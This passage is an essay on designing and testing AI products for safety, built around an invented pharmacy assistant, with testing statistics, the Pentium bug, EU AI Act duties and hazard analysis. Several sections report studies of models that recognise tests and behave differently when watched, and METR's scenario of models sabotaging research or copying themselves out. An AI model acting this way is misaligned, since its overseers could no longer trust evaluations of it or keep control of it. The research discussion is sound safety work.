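# Building safety into the design of AI products, and how design work fits with legal testing and certification

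## What design-side safety means and how it differs from testing

The AI product a company offers its users consists of a model (the trained network that turns an input into an output), the software, tools, interface and instructions around it, and later updates. People can make the product safer by running it, finding out how it fails and containing the failures. They can also use design-side measures, which are choices made while specifying, training and building the product so that a failure cannot happen or does little harm. Testing, whether by the developer or an outsider, gives information about the behaviour sampled, while a design decision changes which behaviour is possible.

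Designing for safety is much older than AI. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, date safety engineering to about 1950, when engineers had to deal with the risks of space flight and some military equipment. At first they worried about things breaking. Software later became a critical part of such systems. Autonomous machines came next, and engineers then had to ask whether a system is safe when it works exactly as intended, which earlier engineers had mostly not considered.

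Experts disagree about how safe design alone can make a system. According to the blog post *Safe by design* (2020), Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, holds that the design should include controls that eliminate or mitigate the hazards, so an accident almost always indicates a design error. The post contrasts her view with that of resilience engineers, many of whom deny that design is enough. They think much of a system's safety comes from people adapting to events nobody planned for.

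### A pharmacy assistant and its hazards

An invented product, an assistant in a pharmacy chain's phone app, makes the vocabulary easier to remember. Customers ask the assistant about medicines, such as whether they can take one with ibuprofen or what to do if they forgot yesterday's tablet, and it reorders their prescriptions. The chain starts with a general-purpose model that a large developer trained, and trains it further on pharmacy questions. It then builds the lookup in the medicine leaflets, the connection to the ordering system, and the screens. The assistant handles one million conversations a month, so a failure that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 occurs about ten times a month.

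Three of the assistant's hazards matter most here. It could state a wrong dose, place an order nobody asked for, or reply poorly to a person in crisis, such as someone who asks about tablets because they are thinking of ending their life.

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and lists kinds such as electric shock, cutting and drowning hazards (entry *hazard*, 2013). The first edition of Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC produced for people who write safety standards, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health or property. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity (Electropedia, entry *risk*, 2013).

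In a garden pond, the water is the hazard and a child drowning is the harm. The risk depends on how likely and how severe that harm is, so a pond next to a nursery school carries more risk than the same pond on a fenced estate. The owner can remove the hazard by filling in the pond, which engineers call an inherently safe design. Or the owner can put up a fence, a protective measure that makes the harm less likely but leaves the hazard in place. Somebody will still leave the gate open one day, and the risk that remains after all the measures is called the residual risk.

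In a pharmacy, a wrong dose of a vitamin and a wrong dose of a blood thinner may be equally probable, but the blood thinner error is far riskier because the harm is more severe. Residual risk is why the first edition of Guide 51 advised against using "safety" as an adjective. Readers are likely to take "safety helmet" as a guarantee, so the guide recommended "protective helmet". The third edition (ISO/IEC, 2014) covers the same subject but puts more weight on reducing risk.

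Verification and validation are also easily confused because they sound alike. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a product meets a specified requirement, while validation confirms that it does its job for the people who use it. If the specification calls for a fence 1.2 metres high, measuring the fence verifies it. Validating it means checking whether that height stops a four-year-old who can climb on a chair. Likewise, an assistant that quotes every leaflet correctly can pass verification but fail validation because half its customers misread its answers.

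### The model is one component

Much discussion of "AI safety" is about models, but the pharmacy's customers use a product that contains one. European law makes the same distinction. According to a recital of the European Union's *AI Act*, models are essential components of AI systems but become systems only with further parts, such as a user interface.

The distinction matters because any of the parts can introduce a hazard. An unwanted order becomes possible only when the chain connects the model to the ordering system, even though the model itself has not changed. McDermid and colleagues illustrate the point with a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start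 work.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can even ask a safety question about a model without specifying a context. Their best example is the phishing email, which is an ordinary message with a link in it. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

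That argument is convincing for misuse, the essay's main subject, but less so for the pharmacy. Narayanan and Kapoor say it applies less strongly to accidents, and they leave overreliance on flawed medical advice out of scope, noting that it makes sense to study models there. A wrong dose is such a case, since part of the fault may well lie in what the model learned. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, seems about right. Some measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and it takes judgement to place each one. This still doesn't make the model the thing to be judged safe. Jeffrey Snover (2026), a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, advises building safe systems instead of waiting for AI to be safe.

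### From concept to updates

The table follows the pharmacy assistant through its life cycle. "Red teaming" in the table means that specialists deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

| Stage | Design decisions | Developer's own tests | External tests and legal assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Should the assistant place orders at all, or only answer questions? | None yet; the team analyses hazards on paper | Usually none |
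| Specification | What must it never do? When must it hand over to a pharmacist? | The team checks that each requirement is one the product could fail | An independent reviewer may read the hazard analysis |
| Training | Which examples does the model learn from? | Sets of medicine questions with known answers | Outside red teaming of the model |
| Integration | Which tools can the model call? What does the customer see before an order goes out? | Trials of the whole product, ordering system included | Outside red teaming of the product |
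| Release | Who gets it first? Who can switch it off? | Last checks against the specification | Final independent tests; conformity assessment, where the law requires one, before sale |
| Updates | What may change without a fresh review? | Repeats of earlier tests; monitoring of real conversations | A new assessment after a substantial modification |

Design decisions appear throughout the table, but the most consequential ones come early, and outsiders usually get involved late. By the time a red team tests the assistant, the chain has long since decided to let it place orders. The red team can report that this was a bad idea, but reversing the decision then takes much more work than it would have at the concept stage.

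Older industries reduce this problem by involving independent reviewers earlier. McDermid and colleagues explain that the analysis requires access to the design, so developers do much of it themselves, under independent scrutiny that generally gets stricter as the possible harm grows. In many sectors, developers also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start it early, keep it up to date throughout the product's life, and submit it to a final independent check before the regulator approves deployment. Updates have historically received less scrutiny than the first release. That practice suits AI products poorly, because their developers may change the model many times a year.

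Updates can also determine whether the law applies. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main duties for high-risk AI systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Except for those meant for public authorities, systems already on the market by then are covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards.

### Saying what would count as failure

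According to the specification row of the table, each requirement must be one that the product could fail. Manheim (2023) gives the fullest argument for this rule in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*.

David Manheim argues that checking something against a requirement makes sense only if it could fall short. His example is a metal rod rated for a certain load, over a certain time, within a certain range of temperatures. An engineer can test whether the rod is fit for a given use, and it may pass at one temperature and fail at another. Manheim wrote that nobody had similarly specified what language models must and must not do, or where people must not use them. A red team could therefore test for known failures but had no standard to judge the results against. He concluded that verifying a model's safety is meaningless without a standard. On his account, a model is unsafe if its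 maker releases it with no statement of its safe uses, no check against a standard and no warning against other uses.

Readers objected, and some of their objections were good. One commenter argued that if a rod in a car meets a safety standard, the car would be just as safe if that standard did not exist. Building with an unrated rod may be stupid, but that is because of what the engineer knows, not because the rod is any different. Another commenter noted that there is no standard for a safe grizzly bear, yet people still talk sensibly about when one is dangerous.

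Manheim replied that he had meant people's claims about safety and their confidence in those claims, and conceded that he had put this less clearly than he hoped. He offered a clumsier title, to the effect that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect unless they can say what being unsafe in that respect would mean. The bear is then no longer a counterexample, because anyone who can describe how a bear hurts people has already named the failure and knows how to check for it.

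Another objection was that failed attacks on a model are evidence even without a safety standard. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tried to get dangerous behaviour out of it and failed. ARC would have been more likely to succeed if that behaviour were easy to produce, so its failure is Bayesian evidence that the behaviour is hard to produce. Manheim answered that if people can recognise some kinds of unsafe behaviour, they do have an idea of what unsafe means. He allowed that a vague description supports a vague idea of safety, and said even that would improve on what he saw around him, which was closer to "I haven't been convinced that it's going to fail and hurt anyone."

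One critic argued that standards are impossible for AI and also unnecessary, since industries that have them still drift into accidents. Manheim's limited but correct reply is that this shows standards are insufficient, but does not show that they are unnecessary.

The reworded argument is persuasive but much weaker than the original, because it requires only a named failure, not an agreed standard. Testing can be useful without a standard, contrary to the original claim. If a red team spends a month trying to make the pharmacy assistant place an unwanted order and never succeeds, the pharmacy chain has learned something, although someone first had to identify unwanted orders as a possible failure.

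The complaint is out of date in one respect. Sixteen large developers have since agreed to publish safety frameworks, and McDermid and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind's framework names thresholds for autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. These are stated failures in a sense, but they don't include a wrong dose of medicine. A pharmacy that relied on its supplier's framework would have a model that had been assessed for bioweapons risk but not for dosing errors.

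So the chain has to write its own statements, and they need to be specific enough that the product can fail them. "The assistant places no order that the customer has not confirmed on a screen showing the medicine and the quantity" meets that standard, while "The assistant behaves responsibly" is too vague. For the person in crisis, the chain will probably have to accept a vaguer statement, because a good reply depends so much on who is asking.

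### What knowledge of the construction adds

Suppose a circuit must correctly divide one 64-bit number by another. The requirement is clear, but testing alone cannot establish that the circuit meets it. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A million copies of the circuit, each doing a billion divisions a second, would need about ten million billion years to try them all.

Engineers trust dividers anyway, because they know how a divider is built. In a simple design, each of 64 sub-circuits produces one bit of the answer. The sub-circuits for adjacent bits should be very similar, and an engineer can explain any differences. Understanding one sub-circuit and those differences therefore covers inputs that nobody will ever try.

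Engineers can reason the same way about parts of the pharmacy assistant. If only one piece of code can send an order, and that code runs only after the customer taps a button, an engineer can read it and conclude that no conversation can directly trigger an unconfirmed order. Engineers cannot check the model this way, because its billions of learned numbers contain no plan they can read. This is one reason to keep the decision to order out of the model.

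Reading a design can also miss errors, and the famous case is again a divider, the one in Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. To divide faster, the chip worked in base 4 and took each digit of the answer from a lookup table with 2,048 cells. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) gives the rule. With remainder p and divisor d, the chip looks up a digit q, which is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and computes the next remainder as 4(p − qd). The method works as long as the remainder never exceeds 8/3 of d in size. Suppose p is just under that limit. The correct digit is 2, and the next remainder is just under 4(8/3 − 2)d, which equals 8/3 of d, so it stays within the limit. In five cells, the faulty table held 0 instead of 2. The chip then subtracted nothing, and the next remainder was about 10.7d, so far over the limit that the calculation could not recover.

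Intel blamed a script that had dropped five entries from the lookup table. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, disagrees, having read the table off the chip with a microscope. He found sixteen missing entries, eleven of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake. Because of a shortcut in the chip's adder, a lookup can land one cell too low, so the designers had to shift some of the table's boundaries. They shifted one that should not have moved. The shortcut's effect on lookups was well known at the time and appeared in published papers.

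Random testing was a poor way to catch this error. Only about one random division in nine billion goes wrong, so a tester who ran a billion of them would have had roughly a nine-in-ten chance of seeing no error. Edelman proves that the chip can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only for divisors with six consecutive ones in particular places. He also quotes the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt on why a deliberate test would have missed the error too. Designers who believe that a cell is unreachable will not write a test for it, and in this case their belief was wrong.

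Running the chip exposed the fault. Intel found it through testing in May 1994, after the Pentium was on sale, and Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, found it independently while working on prime numbers. Edelman notes that knowledge of the design can make such tests far better. For example, William Kahan wrote a tester that picks numbers near the boundaries of the table, where mistakes are most likely.

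Intel calculated that a typical user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested that it could happen every few days. Shirriff mostly sides with Intel, but the company still replaced the chips, at a cost of $475 million.

Shirriff found that Intel put a 2 in every unused cell in the table instead of correcting only the five faulty cells. This left no wrongly empty cell for the chip to read and also simplified the table, cutting it from 112 rows of circuitry to 74.

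## What testing before release can and cannot establish

A billion random divisions would probably have missed the Pentium's fault, but a billion correct results would still have shown that the fault was rare. A simple calculation gives a figure for how rare, and the pharmacy chain can use the same calculation to work out what it has learned when its assistant completes a test without a failure.

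### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose in a fraction p of conversations, and each test conversation is drawn independently from the mix that customers will produce. The probability that n test conversations contain no wrong doses is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. To find the largest p that would still produce no wrong doses in one test run out of 20, the tester sets e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05. This gives np = ln 20 ≈ 2.996, so p is about 3/n.

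If a product completes n independent trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 sets of n trials would be free of failures. This does not mean that the product has a 95% chance of being safe, and the true rate may be far below the bound.

Three hundred clean conversations therefore put an upper bound of 1 in 100 on the rate of wrong doses. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, the chain needs about 300,000 clean conversations, which is nine days of the traffic it expects after launch. Even that would support only the claim that the assistant will give no more than about ten wrong doses a month. An assistant that fails once in 100,000 conversations has a nine in ten chance of getting through 10,000 without a failure, so a test that short would provide almost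 no evidence about so rare a failure. If one wrong dose turns up, the chain needs about 474,000 conversations, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Somebody also has to grade the answers, and if graders miss half the wrong doses, the chain must run twice as many conversations.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers often write a limited set of questions and reword each one many times, and an assistant that handles one wording well tends to handle the others well too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 wordings and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The chain's 300,000 conversations then count as roughly 88,000, and the bound loosens to about 1 in 29,000.

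### How far a clean result should shift a belief

People deciding on a release usually already have a view of the product, and Kaur calculates how much a clean test run should change it. Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the product is bad divided by its probability if the product is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the product is bad by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means the result gave no information about whether the product is bad.

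Kaur takes "bad" to mean a given harm rate and "acceptable" to mean half that rate. When the bad rate is 1%, a prompt comes out clean with probability 0.99 for the bad product and 0.995 for the acceptable one. The ratio of these probabilities is barely below 1, but it is multiplied with each clean prompt. After 138 clean prompts, the odds that the product is bad are halved, and after 458 they fall to a tenth. When the bad rate is 0.1%, however, 520 clean prompts, the size of the widely cited public set of harmful requests AdvBench, give a ratio of only 0.77. Someone who started at even odds would lower their probability that the product is bad only from 50% to about 44%.

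This weakness comes partly from Kaur's choice of comparison, because a failure rate of 0.1% is hard to distinguish from one of 0.05% with any test. But the same clean run would give a ratio of 0.59 even if the comparison were with a product that never fails.

The table combines Kaur's figures with the number of failures each rate would mean for the assistant's million monthly conversations.

| Harm rate | Failures a month | Clean trials that halve the odds | Clean trials that bound the rate (95%) | Clean trials that cut the odds tenfold |
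|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, too few to establish much more than the first row. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling, which is too few for the last row. A chain that uses simulated customers and an automatic grader could probably run more, but it would then have to show that the simulated customers resemble real ones and that the grader catches wrong doses. Testing for unwanted orders can take far fewer trials, because the confirmation button rules out most ways to fail.

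### Why a sharper test beats a longer one

Passing a test is evidence that a product is safe to the extent that an unsafe product would have failed. When a harm is rare and the test uses ordinary prompts, an unsafe product passes nearly as often as a safe one, and adding more ordinary prompts improves the test only slowly.

Suppose instead that a skilled attacker spends a week trying to draw out the harm from the assistant. In Kaur's example, the attacker would succeed 90% of the time with a bad product and 10% of the time with an acceptable one. If the attacker fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or one ninth. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a tester would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence.

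The "attack success rate" that many developers publish can mislead, because an attacker may succeed almost as often against acceptable products as against bad ones. An attacker who succeeds against 90% of bad products and 85% of acceptable ones fails against 10% and 15% respectively. The ratio of those failure rates is about 0.67, little better than the ratio for the 520 prompts. Kaur also warns against counting every message in a campaign as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each depending on the last reply, has run one trial.

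The 90% and 10% figures are invented, and a real team would have to measure its own. The pharmacy chain could build a copy of the assistant that confuses milligrams with micrograms for a few drugs, then count how often its testers notice. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models with known dangerous abilities for comparison, but almost none report how often their tests catch those abilities.

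### When test conditions differ from use

These calculations hold only if test conversations resemble real ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results before release often fail to predict behaviour afterwards. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. In another study, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A pharmacy chain that makes its assistant sound friendlier could therefore make it less safe without seeing much change in its benchmark scores.

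Software around the model can also change the score. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models the same questions from four safety benchmarks, on bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions and wrongly judged refusals. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. One let the model reason in steps with simple tools, another had a second copy of the model criticise the draft, and the "map-reduce" scaffold split each question into parts and merged the answers. The study scored 60,112 answers. When asked directly, the models answered safely 75.9% of the time. The first two scaffolds lowered this rate by less than one percentage point, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 percentage points.

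A large part of the 7.3-point drop may be an effect of measurement rather than a sign that the models became more dangerous. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split the questions up. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras found that removing the options moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, partly because questions with and without options need different scoring methods.

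The averages also hide large differences between models. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that chose a model by its published score and then added such a scaffold could not have predicted whether the score would rise or fall. Gringras did not test document lookups like the pharmacy's leaflet search, so the size of the effect there is unknown, and the chain has to test the assistant as customers will use it.

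Testing before release also has to reflect what customers type. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The attack prompts had a text similarity score of 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, which Kaur could not check. But finding no failures in one kind of conversation does not establish how often a product could fail in another, unless someone can show that the two are alike.

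### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies scored highest in its family.

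This measures an ability that the researchers prompted for. The evidence is messier on whether models use it unasked and act on it. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models, mostly small, and found that 24 could spot tests better than chance. They also sent harmful requests to 35 models under different descriptions. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, which fits the fear that models behave well for examiners. But compliance was lower still, at 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real. Only one of 15 correlations between the study's measures was significant, but it was strong. Models better at spotting tests were less resistant to this kind of framing.

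According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was being tested.

A system does not need much intelligence to recognise a test. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) retells how a researcher evolved simple digital organisms and tried to weed out mutants that copied themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves there, so they passed, then sped up again outside. Carmakers have deliberately built engines that recognise tests and behave differently during them.

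The rule of three would not hold if a model recognised tests in this way. If the model behaves well because it has recognised the test, 300,000 clean conversations are closer to one observation than to 300,000. Recognition matters more for behaviour that a model could hold back than for wrong doses at the pharmacy chain, since a model that has learned a wrong dose will probably state it whether or not anyone is testing.

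### Uses that nobody listed

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues on legal grounds, without measurements, that testing worked better for older AI. A model that predicts whether borrowers will repay has one task, so its developer can compare its predictions with past cases whose outcomes are known. Such a test has a clear target and covers the intended use, and another evaluator can repeat it and get the same result. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its behaviour depends on what later companies build with it. The pharmacy assistant falls in between, because the chain has given it a purpose but users can type anything into it, including a question about the dog's tablets.

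Testers usually hope that success on the questions they chose will carry over to similar ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested how far it does by giving 18 models 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of one original and three close variants. At least three of four people had solved each original. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, the same five succeeded on an average of only 85.8% of families.

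The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries and gave 16 correct answers in a row 92.4% of the time. If each try were independent, the second figure would have been only about 70%. It was higher because the model failed a few questions nearly every time and almost never failed the rest. With such a model, testers learn more from asking a new question than from repeating one it has passed. The weaker models were also inconsistent on the same question, so their testers need to repeat questions as well as ask new ones.

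A model can pass a test question and fail a close variant of it. In one set of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions produced few failures. A tester who happened to use only one of those three would have found almost no failures.

These figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the pharmacy's typed questions should get fewer wrong answers, but the chain should be careful about letting customers photograph a label and ask what it says.

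### When a check at release comes too late

Even a perfect test just before release would miss any harm an AI model does earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes this case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Crash tests suit cars because the danger begins when people drive them, but a powerful AI model could do damage while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal it, and employees could misuse it in secret. During training or internal use, the model might also pursue goals its developers never intended, and sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. METR therefore wants developers to forecast dangerous abilities before training, test for them before widespread internal use at the latest, and secure the model early.

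Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, had made a similar argument two years earlier. Product-safety rules prevent harm by letting a product have influence only after it has passed a check, so they fail if an AI system can gain influence before anyone checks it.

The argument is sound for systems that powerful, but neither essay measures how likely such harms are. Both essays also leave room for the release check. METR calls it "likely a necessary measure", and Korzekwa expects that such rules may be useful when combined with others. The argument applies much more to the developer that trained the pharmacy's model than to the pharmacy. A half-built assistant on an engineer's laptop can hurt hardly anyone unless the team has connected it to the live ordering system, because a test conversation can then send somebody real medicine.

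### What testing does well

A competent test rarely misses common failures. If the assistant mishandles one conversation in 50, the chance that 300 independent test conversations reveal no failures is about 1 in 400. Seven of the eight suites Kaur reviewed have at least the 299 prompts needed to test for a 1% harm rate. Kaur also finds that when failures are this common, 520 prompts with no failures are stronger evidence than a single observed failure.

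One reproducible case is enough to show that a product is capable of a rare failure, but no number of clean runs can rule that failure out. Testing is therefore valuable for finding failures that no designer thought of. Bengio and colleagues note that red teams, unlike fixed benchmarks, can adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, but they warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. A fixed benchmark can still expose an unexpected problem, as when a fall in map-reduce scores led Gringras to investigate the lost answer options.

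Tests also check designers' beliefs about their own work. Intel's engineers believed the chip would never reach certain cells of its table, and running the chip proved them wrong. The pharmacy's engineers may be just as sure that the app never sends an order without a tap on the confirmation screen. A tester can tap twice, or cut the phone's connection just after the tap so that the app sends the order again. If two boxes of blood thinner arrive, the engineers were wrong, and they know which code to examine.

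## Setting the purpose and finding the hazards before building

A tester gets the duplicate order by cutting the phone's connection. The pharmacy's engineers could have found this fault on paper, before they wrote any code. Hazard analysis is the search for such faults in a design. Before starting it, the chain has to decide what the assistant is for and how much harm it will accept.

### The statement of purpose

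CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards bodies with the number prEN 18228, takes its definition of intended purpose from the AI Act. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documents. To be of any help to designers, the description has to name the users, the setting and the exclusions. The pharmacy's might read:

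> The assistant answers questions about medicines the chain sells and reorders repeat prescriptions. Its users are adults with an account who ask about their own medicines, usually at home with no pharmacist nearby. It does not diagnose illness, give doses for children under 12 or advise anyone to change a prescribed dose.

The chain then has to list reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose that it can expect from ordinary human behaviour or other systems. The draft's notes cover both intentional and unintentional misuse, which need not be malicious. For example, parents will ask about a feverish toddler, a daughter will log in as her father and ask about his heart tablets, and somebody will try to reorder strong painkillers two weeks early.

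The "other systems" include other AI systems, such as the agents that people now let operate their phones. An agent could tap the confirmation button by itself, so a tap would no longer show that the customer had agreed to the order.

Vagueness at this stage causes trouble later. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) lists root causes of AI risk, starting with an inadequate description of the conditions in which the system will operate. The paper assigns this cause to four of the five stages in its life cycle, all except modelling. A team that has not decided whether children's doses are in scope does not know which data to collect, which questions to test or which conversations to watch after launch.

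### A narrow purpose on paper

European law sorts AI systems largely by their intended purpose, so how a company words that purpose has legal consequences. Suppose a pharmacy chain writes that its AI assistant "helps customers take their medicines correctly", and its lawyers change this to "provides general information about medicines and does not replace a pharmacist". The lawyers' version is more likely to keep the assistant out of the high-risk class. The AI Act's duty to plan for foreseeable misuse applies to high-risk systems, so a narrow enough wording can also free the chain from the legal duty to consider how people will really use the product.

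Customers still ask the same questions after the chain excludes a use. Suppose 200,000 of the million monthly conversations involve a dose, and 3% of those, or 6,000, are about a child. If the assistant gets one child's dose in 1,000 wrong because nobody trained or tested it on children's doses, the excluded use alone produces six wrong doses a month.

The definition limits this tactic somewhat, because it includes sales material. If an advertisement shows a mother asking about her toddler's fever, the chain can hardly argue that children's doses were never part of the purpose. But customers will ask about their children even if no advertisement suggests it.

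A narrow purpose is still good design when the product enforces it, because it keeps the hazard analysis manageable. Designers can check this by asking, for each excluded use, what in the product prevents it. If only the terms of use rule it out, that use belongs in the hazard analysis like any other.

### How much harm to accept

Under the draft standard, providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but the draft does not specify acceptable levels. Separate clauses cover the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and an annex covers the evidence behind these criteria. Providers must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art when they judge whether a system is fit to sell.

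There are good reasons to leave the numbers out. The draft covers AI systems of every kind, from providers of every size, and harms to fundamental rights as well as to health. No single figure could suit both a medicines assistant and a program that sorts job applications, and there is no agreed unit for the harm of an unfair rejection. The acceptable level of risk also depends on the benefit. If customers would otherwise guess their dose, an assistant that is occasionally wrong may still prevent more injuries than it causes. A fixed number would go out of date as the technology improved, and some companies would stop making their products safer once they reached it.

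One objection is that the provider saves money by choosing a lenient limit, and the people who bear the risk have no say in it. Two pharmacy chains with identical assistants could set limits a hundredfold apart and both follow the procedure. An assessor could confirm that each chain had a criterion, had evidence for it and had met it. The reference to the state of the art would give the assessor some grounds to call the looser limit too loose, but no number to compare it with.

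Leaving the levels open seems right for a standard this broad, but it is a weak way to control physical injuries in an established trade. A medicines regulator could set a limit on wrong doses, and probably should. Until one does, the chain's own criterion is most useful if managers write it down before they see any test results, because a limit chosen afterwards tends to be one the product has already met. They should also compare it with something outside the project, such as how often the chain's pharmacists give a wrong dose.

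### From harms a month to a rate per conversation

Suppose the managers decide to accept at most one serious injury every ten years from a wrong dose. Ten years is 120 months, so at a million conversations a month, the limit is one injury in 120 million conversations. That rate is far too low for any test to confirm.

Most wrong doses injure nobody, however, so the chain can set a looser limit on the wrong doses themselves. Suppose that one customer in 50 who reads a wrong dose acts on it, and that one in 20 of those suffers a serious injury. These figures are invented, and the chain would have to find its own. One wrong dose in 1,000 then leads to a serious injury, so the tolerable number of wrong doses a month is

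(1/120) ÷ (1/50 × 1/20) ≈ 8.3,

or about one in 120,000 conversations. By the rule of three, testers need 360,000 clean conversations to support that claim. They can save effort by testing only conversations that involve a dose. The same 8.3 errors spread over 200,000 such conversations give a limit of one in 24,000, which takes 72,000 clean trials. The six wrong doses a month from questions about children would use up most of the allowance.

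The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If one customer in five acts on a wrong dose, instead of one in 50, the limit tightens to one in 1.2 million conversations and the test grows to 3.6 million conversations. Then it is probably better to change the design, for example by having the app display the leaflet's dosing table instead of the model's wording.

The limit also depends on the number of conversations. If that number doubles, the error rate has to halve to keep injuries at one every ten years. The chain should therefore write its criterion as a number of injuries over time and recalculate the allowed error rate as the product grows.

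The chain cannot count poor replies to people in crisis this way, but it can set a criterion for something it can observe, such as the share of these conversations in which the first reply offers a helpline and a way to reach a human.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

One day in Washington State, a fleet of car ferries came to a standstill because rental cars would not start on arrival. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, and carrying the parked cars across the water set off the devices. The ferries, cars and devices had all worked as designed.

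Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this story and others in *STPA Handbook* to explain why they look for more than broken parts. In another, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced false signals when they unfolded, as engineers knew they would. The software's requirements didn't mention this, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. People and software give commands to the parts of the system below them and receive information back, and an accident happens when the commands fail to keep the system within safe limits. An analyst identifies the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists the commands that could be unsafe, and works out what could cause each one. The pharmacy's reorder function is small enough to show all four steps.

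### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For reordering, the chain might list death or injury (L1), wasted medicine or money (L2) and disclosure of someone's health information (L3).

STPA uses "hazard" in a narrower sense than the general "potential source of harm". It means a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard but the wind that carries it to a town is not, because the designers cannot control the wind. The reorder function has these hazards:

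- **H1:** A customer receives medicine that differs from the current prescription in drug, strength or quantity. (L1, L2)
- **H2:** A customer's prescribed medicine does not arrive before the last supply runs out. (L1)
- **H3:** Someone else learns from an order what the customer takes. (L3)

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard, so "the model invents a drug name" belongs later in the analysis, among the causes. They also advise against the word "unsafe", because "the assistant places an unsafe order" doesn't specify what would make the order unsafe. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards is usually too detailed.

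Restating a hazard as the condition that must hold instead gives a first safety constraint. H1 becomes "Customers receive only the drug, strength and quantity on their current prescription." Another constraint states what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway: "If a wrong order leaves the dispensary, the chain must detect it and reach the customer before they take the medicine."

### The control structure

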